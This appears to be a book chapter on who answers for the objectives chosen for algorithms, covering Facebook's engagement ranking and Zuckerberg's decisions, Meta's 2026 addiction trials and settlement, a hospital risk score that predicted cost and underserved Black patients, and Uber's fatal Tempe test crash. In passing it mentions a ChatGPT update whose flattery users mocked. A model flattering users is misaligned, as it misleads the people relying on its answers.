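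In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported what European political parties had told the company. One party's social media team in Poland estimated that the algorithm had caused the negative share of its posts to rise from half to 80%. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These accounts are more credible because they were specific and against the parties' own interest, and because the researchers had heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, although politicians may like to blame an algorithm for their own choices.

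Other evidence in the Journal's investigation is weaker. A risk consultancy found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in the autumn of 2017, but that period began before the ranking changed and included a constitutional crisis. Breitbart, a combative right-wing news site, lost 46% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, so the change did not simply favour the most partisan publishers.

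Facebook's integrity team, which worked to improve the quality and trustworthiness of what people saw, found in early tests that reducing downstream MSI for posts on civic and health topics also reduced the spread of false content. Facebook adopted that change in spring 2020 and made similar ones in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed to Zuckerberg that the company extend the change.

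She described his response in a memo to colleagues that April. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote. She said he was open to testing the idea, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

This meant that a fix for a fault in MSI could be blocked because it lowered MSI. Unlike OpenAI's testers, who had only a vague impression to set against good metrics, Stepanov's team had test results. The team still lost because Zuckerberg had already decided which metric took priority. Her memo is a second-hand summary and does not specify how large a loss he would have considered "material". A fair rule would also have specified how much reduction in false content could justify a given loss of MSI.

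When Facebook eventually gave the angry reaction no weight, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence but were just as active. This change was narrower than the one Stepanov proposed, so it doesn't show how hers would have affected activity. In August 2021, well over a year after her meeting with Zuckerberg, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to the likelihood that someone would comment on or share political content.

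### Facebook's defence

Lars Backstrom, the vice president who oversaw News Feed ranking, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had an integrity team to deal with this. However, the proposal that Zuckerberg declined to extend came from that team. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions in American society had been growing for decades. The staff had claimed only that the ranking rewarded people for making things worse.

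In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021), Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, accused the Journal's series of mischaracterising the company's work and denied that Facebook systematically ignored inconvenient research. Leaked memos can mislead, because worried people write more warnings than others do, and the integrity staff were not responsible for keeping users from leaving. Cameron and colleagues found that when one employee criticised ranking in a 2018 presentation, others disagreed in the comments. These are good reasons to doubt that the documents describe the whole company, but they do little to weaken Stepanov's account of a particular meeting.

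### What experiments have found

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether replacing engagement ranking changes how angry or divided people are. The researchers ran the study with Meta around the 2020 US election, and 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users agreed to take part. For three months, a randomly chosen group on each platform saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual ranking.

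People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and hostility to the other side did not change significantly. In a companion experiment, the researchers removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Those users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events, but did not become less polarised.

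These results are evidence against the simplest version of the accusation, that Facebook's ranking was turning individual users into extremists. However, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the ordinary feed probably contained less misinformation than usual.

The design also could not measure the effect that had worried Facebook's researchers in 2019, which was that political parties adapted their posts to the ranking. A Polish party decides what to post by looking at what succeeds among all users. If an experimenter changes the feeds of a few thousand people, the party has no reason to become more polite, and those people still see posts written for the old ranking. Testing the effect would require changing the ranking for a whole country, or at least for everyone who follows a set of publishers.

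An experiment on Twitter found a clearer effect on what people see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed for about 800 users in early 2023. Of the political posts the ranking selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. So there is fairly good evidence that engagement ranking can promote angry material people do not want, but much less evidence that it changes their political views within a few months. None of these experiments tested the lawsuits' claim that Instagram's design harms teenagers' mental health.

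### A goal or a forecast?

Zuckerberg had told Congress that he did not give Instagram's staff goals for increasing the time people spent on the app. In February 2026 he had to defend that statement before a Los Angeles jury. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as KGM, said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. Hers was a bellwether case, one of a few that courts try first because the results may guide thousands of similar claims.

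In a 2015 email, Zuckerberg sought a 12% increase in the time users spent. Fox News' *Social media addiction trial resumes in LA*, an opinion article, describes this as his goal for 2016, although press accounts differ on the period. WYSU (2026) reports another document with a goal of increasing the time that 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, which officially bars children under 13. A 2016 email, later used as evidence in a federal trial in Oakland, described Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*.

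In a deposition for a New Mexico case, Zuckerberg said that time spent had been one of the company's major engagement goals, but that the company had focused on other metrics from "sometime during 2017" (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*). The adoption of MSI gives his account some support, because the company expected that change to reduce time spent.

Two documents from 2022 are harder to reconcile with his account. One listed "milestones" in which average daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026, an increase of 15%, or more than 36 hours a year for each user. Zuckerberg denied that milestones were goals, and KVIA quotes him as saying, "If we do good work, this is something we expect to see." The other was a performance review in which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, discussed his main goal. California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies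 in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* reports that this was to keep the app culturally relevant "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens".

A forecast and a goal can be the same number, but people respond differently when they are about to miss it. Suppose Instagram's engineers find that switching off late-night notifications for teenagers would cut average use by one minute a day. If 46 minutes is a forecast, the company can make the change and lower the forecast to 45. If it is a goal, the team has a reason to reject the change or make up the minute elsewhere. In Mosseri's review, the figure looks more like a goal, because the review connects time spent with how he judged his own work. It is unclear whether anyone's pay, or any launch, depended on reaching 46 minutes.

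Zuckerberg also defended time spent as a "proxy" for whether people found Instagram valuable, much as OpenAI defended tracking return visits. The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked whether people might also do more of something because they were addicted to it. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) records his answer: "I think that that can be true, but I don't think that applies here." To know that, the company would have needed a second measure that distinguished satisfied users from compulsive ones. Lanier showed the jury an internal document that referred to "known negative effects" of more screen time, including disrupted sleep.

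### The verdicts and the settlement

According to Fortune (2026), a Los Angeles jury awarded KGM a total of $6 million in March 2026, and Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, said they would appeal. The companies had argued that her difficulties came mainly from a troubled home life that began before she used either product. The verdict concerned the design of the platforms as a whole, so it did not establish how much any particular target had contributed to her difficulties.

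New Mexico sued Meta under consumer protection law, accusing it of failing to disclose what it knew about addiction and child sexual exploitation on its platforms. The jury's verdict in March also went against the company. By August the case had led to $942 million in damages and penalties and an order to change the platforms in the state, according to Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026).

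A larger trial began in Oakland on 18 August, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey as the first of 29 states to have their claims heard. Just over a week later, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* reports that the company will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if rival companies accept similar limits. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) also reports a separate settlement with Texas for more than $1 billion. If Meta pays the full $17.1 billion, its average annual payment over ten years will be less than 1% of its 2025 revenue, which Jamaica Gleaner (2026) gives as $201 billion.

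The agreement is also a consent judgment, meaning that a court can enforce it. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved it. The main terms for users under 18, many of which a parent can relax, are:

- a limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram together, and a block between midnight and 6am
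- no notifications during school hours or at night
- no display of the number of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- the option of a chronological feed that an algorithm has not personalised

The settlement considerably changes oversight of Meta. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes an independent auditor with wide access to information, who must report regularly and may take concerns directly to the attorneys general. The attorneys general can go back to court, so outside parties can now question Meta and impose consequences. The settlement also sets one new performance measure, requiring Meta to respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

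Neither Calvert nor the attorney general lists any term restricting what Meta's algorithms may maximise or what goals its managers may set. The time limit mostly restrains the heaviest users, such as KGM, who once spent 16 hours on Instagram in a day. The limit is more than twice 46 minutes, so Instagram could comply fully and still raise average daily use to that level. If rivals accept similar terms and the limit falls to one hour, it will still be above the average. The chronological feed removes engagement ranking, but only for teenagers who choose it.

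Calvert calls the settlement a ten-year experiment, after which Meta's obligations expire. The settlement also ended the trial before Zuckerberg, whom the states had expected to call, could testify. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue, so he may still testify in another court.

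### The claims against Zuckerberg himself

About two dozen families tried to hold Zuckerberg personally liable. They alleged that he had ignored repeated warnings about the risks to children and concealed them from the public. In her first ruling on this, in April 2024, Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that he had no personal duty to disclose safety information without a "special relationship" with users (Insurance Journal, 2024).

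The plaintiffs then argued that Zuckerberg had directed Meta's concealment as its "guiding spirit". In November 2024, the judge rejected that argument too, in 25 suits under the laws of 13 states. She found too few specifics about what he had done and wrote that "control of corporate activity alone is insufficient", according to KSL's *Meta's Zuckerberg not liable in lawsuits over social media harm to children*. The claims against Meta continued.

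The ruling left some room for new evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Avoids Personal Liability in Meta Addiction Suits* quotes the judge as saying that evidence disclosed before a trial might reveal "more active participation". A memo like Stepanov's could connect an executive to a specific decision, although hers concerned misinformation, not concealment from children. Shareholders can instead invoke directors' duty to oversee the company, which a later section covers.

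### Who answers for the targets

Zuckerberg chose the objective in 2018 and confirmed its priority in 2020. He also acknowledged setting the earlier goals for time spent. Hagey and Horwitz do not name the people who decided that a significant comment was worth 30 likes, though that choice strongly influenced which posts spread.

Facebook's data scientists knew the limits of MSI within months, and Stepanov had told Zuckerberg about them by April 2020. Jurors in Oakland heard recorded testimony from Elena Davis, a Meta researcher who had reported that the company could make Facebook less habit-forming.

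The integrity team could get narrow changes made, but Zuckerberg had the final say on broad ones. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director, told the Oakland court that product changes happened only when Zuckerberg ordered them and that "If Mark makes something a priority, mountains move in months". Bejar is a committed critic who had not worked directly with Zuckerberg since 2015, but Stepanov's memo supports him on this point. Zuckerberg also controls most of the shareholder votes, so the board could not easily have overruled him.

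If the plaintiffs are right, children and their families bore the worst of the harm. Meta's shareholders are paying for the settlement. Zuckerberg has had to explain himself under oath, but the courts have not ordered him to pay anything. When he testified, nobody at OpenAI had yet done the same over the ChatGPT update.

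## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

OpenAI and Meta chose the objectives for products they built, tested and released themselves. Hospitals often buy their AI systems, so the vendor decides what a system predicts and the hospital uses the predictions in patient care.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes. These programmes give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. They are expensive, so hospitals try to reserve them for the patients who will benefit most. By industry estimates, scores of this type are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

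Hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the company that made the score had trained its algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost over the next year. At any score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, although the algorithm did not use race.

### How much sicker

Unlike most outsiders, the researchers could see the algorithm's inputs, training target and scores, and link them to what later happened to the patients. Their records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

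The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their primary care doctors information from medical records and insurance claims and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them.

At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses can miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor, so Obermeyer and colleagues also compared blood pressure readings and laboratory results. Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

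To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used how ill each patient actually was that year, which nobody can know in advance, so 46.5% indicates the size of the gap and is not a realistic target for a better score.

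Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. Their share above the threshold should have been higher, because they had 1.9 active conditions on average and white patients had 1.2. A hospital manager could easily have missed the problem, because comparing only the two percentages would have suggested that the programme favoured Black patients.

### Why an accurate prediction misranked patients

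Anna, who is white, and Ruth, who is Black, are invented patients who are equally ill. Both have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and anaemia. Anna sees a specialist whenever her doctor suggests it, and each of her conditions costs $3,000 a year to treat. Ruth loses a day's pay for every appointment, so she goes less often, and each of her conditions costs $2,400 a year. Next year Anna's care will cost $12,000 and Ruth's $9,600.

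Suppose the hospital enrols everyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will select Anna but not Ruth. Ruth would qualify if she developed a fifth condition, since 5 × $2,400 = $12,000, but she would then be sicker than Anna and have the same score. She would also qualify if her neglected kidney disease put her in hospital, which is what the programme exists to prevent.

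Among the hospital's patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was therefore well calibrated for cost, meaning that a given score corresponded to roughly the same spending in both groups. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, and more of the spending on their care went to emergency visits and dialysis.

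Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible reasons. Poverty makes care harder to reach even for people with insurance, and many Black patients have reason to distrust the health system. Doctors' behaviour may contribute too. In an experiment in Oakland, other researchers randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors, and those with Black doctors took up significantly more of the preventive care they were offered. The hospital data can't show how much each reason mattered, but a better prediction of cost would not have helped Ruth in any case.

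### Changing the target

The researchers then trained three new algorithms on the same hospital's data, again without race, changing only the outcome each one predicted. "Avoidable" costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

| Trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
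|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three algorithms were reasonably good at finding patients who were ill or expensive, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the top row to the bottom. Whoever chose the target largely decided who would get help, even though the choice only modestly affected the usual measures of accuracy.

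The middle row weakens the business case for predicting total cost. Care management does not reduce spending overall. It increases some spending, such as on primary care, and works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital. A hospital that cared only about money would therefore have had good reason to prefer the algorithm trained on avoidable cost, which also selected about 50% more Black patients than the one trained on total cost.

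A count of chronic conditions may not be the right target. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care, but the experiments did not test this. If nurses can do more for people at an earlier stage of illness, hospitals need a target that measures expected benefit, which is much harder to obtain.

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the score's maker, which they do not name. The company repeated the analysis on national data for 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested keeping the model and replacing its target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This change reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

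The company responded well, and the researchers began working with it, unpaid, on an improved version for a later release. But the company had data on millions of patients and was able to compare their illnesses by race once outsiders asked, so it could probably have made the same comparison before selling the score.

### How teams settle on a target

Developers usually choose a target without debating what they value. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. The team's definition of the problem was always open to negotiation, and people rarely discussed its ethical side explicitly.

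Managers tend to start with a vague goal, and somebody has to turn it into a quantity that appears in the data. Passi and Barocas give the example of an employer who wants "good" sales staff. Being personable is hard to measure, so the employer may settle for predicted sales figures. Standard data mining guides tell teams to convert a business goal into a technical problem but barely explain how. In practice, teams adjust the goal to fit the available data as much as they search for data to fit the goal.

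Cost had an advantage in such a negotiation because insurance claims record it precisely for every patient, whereas no single number measures health. Passi and Barocas studied a car-lending project, so they can only suggest how the maker of the hospital score chose cost. But the rest of the industry, including non-profit hospitals and government agencies, chose cost too, so carelessness at one company is a poor explanation.

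Sometimes the choice of a target is plainly a choice about whom to serve. Passi and Barocas describe universities that predict how strongly a discount will sway each applicant. A university can gain $240,000 over four years by splitting one poor student's $20,000 scholarship among four richer students who will pay the rest of their fees. The hospital score was harder to question because people took predicted cost to be a measure of need.

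Testing did not expose the mistake because the testers used the same target. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, evaluated ten widely used risk algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. The evaluation would have shown a hospital which product forecast spending best, but not whether spending was the right thing to forecast.

*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes a test of whether the proposed target also predicts related outcomes. The test is sensible, but cost would probably have passed it. In the experiments above, the 3% of patients with the highest predicted costs had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, so high cost indicated illness on average. The problem appeared only when the researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score.

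### The maker, the hospital and the doctor

The maker knew that its algorithm predicted cost, because it had chosen that target. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with similar needs. Anyone who connected these facts could have suspected the result. Kroll and colleagues write that the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but failed to see that their proxy concealed bias. Leaving race out of the data may have reassured them, and would also have reassured a customer who checked only the list of inputs.

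The hospital did not design the score, but it had the medical records, laboratory results and patients' self-reported race, which the study shows were enough to find the problem. It may also have had a reason not to look, because it treated these patients under risk-based contracts. Such contracts generally make a hospital bear some of the cost when care is expensive, so a list of costly patients was useful to it whether or not they were the sickest.

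Doctors could recommend a patient for the programme if they saw that she was ill. But they could not see the pattern across thousands of patients, and the hospital did not prompt them about anyone whose score was below the 55th percentile. The enrolment figures suggest that doctors corrected very little of the score's error. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. They would have made up 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been selected at random, and 26.9% if the hospital had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each score. The hospital could therefore have done much better without replacing the score.

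Splitting the work this way creates the problem of many hands across several organisations, and people at each point can sincerely believe that someone else is responsible. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who develop AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always saw addressing it as somebody else's job.

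One interviewee who developed general methods compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment who cannot stop a customer from turning the pipe into gun barrels. Another built demonstrations of translation software from existing parts. He said he wasn't fully responsible for the parts, because others had made them, or for biased translations, because others would use them. "I believe that the final responsibility lies at the client's side," he said. A student working on software to detect cancer admitted he didn't know what the X-ray machine that produced his data looked like.

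Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, which means building software from self-contained parts so that engineers can use a part without understanding how it works inside. Modularity is good engineering, but it encourages people to treat the consequences as self-contained too. The study's sample was small and recruited partly through personal contacts, and it can't show how common these attitudes are or what the makers of the hospital score thought.

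Some interviewees did act on harms outside their own part of the work. A client asked one engineer's team to track the movements of garment workers. She looked through the footage, saw that they worked from 6am to 9pm, and realised that the system would record their breaks as doing nothing. Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. Widder and Nafus note that she may have been the only person on the team to inspect the data. In the hospital's case, nobody had the job of connecting what the doctors saw in their patients to the target, which the maker controlled.

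*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why a buyer may not learn of risks that its suppliers create. Suppliers may keep information confidential or fail to notice a risk, and some risks arise only when several companies' products work together. The paper proposes keeping the buyer primarily responsible and giving suppliers additional duties based on what each contributed, knew, controlled and could prevent. By those standards, the maker of the score bears most of the responsibility for choosing cost, though the hospital also bears substantial responsibility for using the score to measure need without checking it.

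### What US rules now ask of hospitals

Federal rules already give the buyer of a risk score its own duty to avoid discrimination. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids health programmes that receive federal money to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under it (Federal Register, 2024) that includes a section on "patient care decision support tools". According to McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*, the rule prohibits health-care providers from discriminating through such tools, including AI. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* adds that organisations must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use them. A hospital therefore cannot answer a complaint just by saying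 that someone else supplied the score.

The section on decision tools appears to remain in force as of late 2026. A federal court struck down parts of the rule in October 2025, but only where they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. The official notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list the section on decision tools among the void provisions, and it confirms that the other provisions remain in force. In June 2026 HHS said it would continue to enforce the rule's protections against race discrimination.

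A change to the regulations under a different law has made that promise less certain for cases like this one. In July HHS (2026) announced the end of disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits race discrimination in federally funded programmes. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions From Title VI Regulations* (2026) explains that those regulations had covered conduct with a discriminatory effect as well as a discriminatory purpose. HHS made the change without inviting public comment, and it took effect immediately.

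The maker of the hospital score left race out of its data, and the researchers described the bias as inadvertent, so the score is a clear case of discriminatory effect without discriminatory intent. HHS says it will still pursue intentional discrimination, according to The Daily Signal's *HHS Restores Individual-Based Civil Rights*. The senior Democrat on the House Education and Workforce Committee objected in *Ranking Member Scott Statement on ED and HHS Eliminating Disparate Impact Provisions* (2026) that harmful policies would now "go unchecked and unexamined". It is unclear whether HHS would use the section 1557 rule against a tool that unintentionally harms Black patients. The two sets of regulations rest on different laws, but the same HHS office enforces both.

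Hospitals may also find it harder to learn what they are buying. The government certifies medical record software and had required developers to disclose information, called source attributes, about decision-support tools and to manage the tools' risks. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that a rule published on 28 October removes both requirements, effective 28 December. Developers may still have obligations under contracts, medical device rules and anti-discrimination law. A hospital that wants to know what a score predicts, and how it performs for different groups of patients, would be wise to cover this in the contract.

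ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) describes a proposal by Senator Bill Cassidy to divide oversight of AI health products between the Food and Drug Administration and the office that certifies record software. The proposal would subject higher-risk tools to rigorous scrutiny and let lower-risk ones reach hospitals more easily. A score that allocates nurses' time may look low-risk compared with one that diagnoses cancer, so the way the law separates the two categories would greatly affect how closely such a score is reviewed. The draft was open for comment until 1 December.

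The evidence on whether hospitals test the tools they buy is limited. Olsen (2026) reports in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that the health sector asked HHS for help evaluating AI tools and governing their use. This suggests that many organisations do not feel able to do this alone, but it doesn't show how many try.

A hospital can do the basic check simply by comparing how ill patients of different races are when their scores are similar. But it needs enough patients for the comparison to be reliable. Even the large hospital in the study had only about 530 yearly records of Black patients above the automatic threshold over three years, and a hospital a tenth of its size would have had about 50. Makers can pool data from many customers, which is a good reason to require them to run the test too.

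### Who answers for predicting cost

The maker chose cost as the target, and the hospital chose to treat the resulting score as a measure of need. Stepanov's memo at Facebook recorded Zuckerberg's decision about a metric, but no similar document has connected a named person at the maker or the hospital to the choice of cost.

Both organisations could have discovered the score's limits from data they held, but independent researchers found them instead. At OpenAI and Facebook, by contrast, staff had warned of a problem and lost the argument. Giving worried employees a veto would have achieved little with the risk score, since nobody is known to have raised a concern. Someone needed to be assigned to compare the scores of equally ill patients.

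The maker could have changed the target at any time, as it showed when the researchers contacted it. The hospital could have refused the score or combined it with its own health data. Doctors could make exceptions for individual patients.

Sick Black patients lost places in the programme to healthier white patients. Unlike the users who mocked ChatGPT's flattery, they had no way of noticing, because a patient who is never offered extra care doesn't know that a score ruled her out. Obermeyer and colleagues did not estimate how many hospital stays or deaths followed, and they report no penalty for the maker or the hospital.

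## Uber's fatal test drive in Tempe

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about 10pm. The car, a Volvo XC90 SUV, was driving itself while an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to supervise it. Sensors, cameras and phone records captured almost every second before the crash, whereas nobody noticed the harm done by the hospital risk score until researchers looked for it.

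The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report on the crash after 20 months. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car's software did and examines how Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, the unit developing the car, ran its tests.

### The last six seconds

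The car carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Its software labelled each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", then used the label and the object's earlier positions to predict where it would go.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label given to Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
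| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round her |
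| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software detects an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez turns the wheel |

Herzberg was crossing the road throughout, but the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. It could not calculate speed or direction from a single position, so it treated her as stationary after each change. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict movement, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane.

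The software never labelled her as a pedestrian, and even that label might not have been enough, because the software did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be trying to cross. It could predict such a crossing only if it continuously recognised the person as a pedestrian and observed which way they moved. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing in the middle of the road. Uber trained its operators to watch for them. The company therefore knew about the hazard but relied on the operator to deal with it.

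By the time the software detected an emergency, avoiding Herzberg would have required harder braking than Uber allowed it to use. It then began what Uber called "action suppression", holding back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It didn't alert the operator when this began. After that second, it would brake as hard as its limits permitted if that could still prevent a crash. If not, it would only sound an alarm and slow gradually, braking less than it would have if the crash were avoidable.

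The one-second delay alone was probably not decisive. Uber also limited how quickly braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that a car that began braking immediately would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph under that limit. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s. Predicting her path two or three seconds earlier would have made a much greater difference.

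### False alarms and missed hazards

Uber told investigators that it suppressed braking because the software might detect a hazard that wasn't there and make an extreme manoeuvre. That was a reasonable concern. Uber's self-driving test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking, but a car that stops abruptly for no visible reason is likely to be hit from behind.

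Reducing false alarms has a drawback, as in this hypothetical example. Suppose that over 10,000 miles the software detects 1,000 apparent emergencies, only 20 of which are real. It scores each from 0 to 100 by how likely a collision seems, and brakes hard if the score reaches a threshold the engineers chose.

| Threshold | Needless hard stops | Miles per needless stop | Real emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
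| 50 | 200 | 50 | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| 70 | 50 | 200 | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 8 of 20 (40%) |

A manager who sets a limit of one needless stop every 1,000 miles also accepts that the car will miss 40% of real emergencies, even though the target covers only needless stops. Better software can reduce both kinds of error, but until the engineers have it, they can reduce one only by increasing the other. 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* suggests a more flexible rule, under which a car would need to be surer of a hazard before braking hard with another vehicle close behind than on an empty road.

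The operator has to catch what the software misses. If she watches the road constantly and catches 19 of every 20 hazards, fewer than one of the eight missed emergencies will get past her on average. If she looks away a third of the time and catches nothing then, about three will. A high threshold may be acceptable in a prototype with a reliable backup, so whether Uber's choice was safe depended on what else could stop the car.

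### The protections Uber removed

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's engineers had set both to switch off whenever the car drove itself. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and because the car's brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing one system's commands over the other's.

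Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system should have priority. Uber had resumed testing with both systems on by December 2018, so the obstacles could be overcome.

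Uber had also halved the number of operators in each car. Until autumn 2017, one operator watched the road while a second noted anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet that made the notes simpler to enter. Uber told investigators that the change let it run more test cars. The operator occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice if she was looking at something else. Fortune (2018), relaying a New York Times investigation, reported that Uber made the change despite safety concerns. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators, according to Fortune (2019).

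A camera recorded the operator, but managers seldom watched the video, and usually did so only after a report that someone had broken a rule. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary rules said that using a phone while driving would lead to dismissal. Regular checks would probably have caught more operators. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash. Uber had given her a bonus for the last quarter of 2017 based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which directly measured whether she watched the road.

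Nobody at the unit had the sole job of assessing how these changes affected the overall risk. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report* says that the unit had a technical system safety team but no separate division for operational safety, no safety manager and no formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was expected to act as safety manager as well as run the tests, so the same person was responsible for the number of cars on the road and for the risk that came with adding more.

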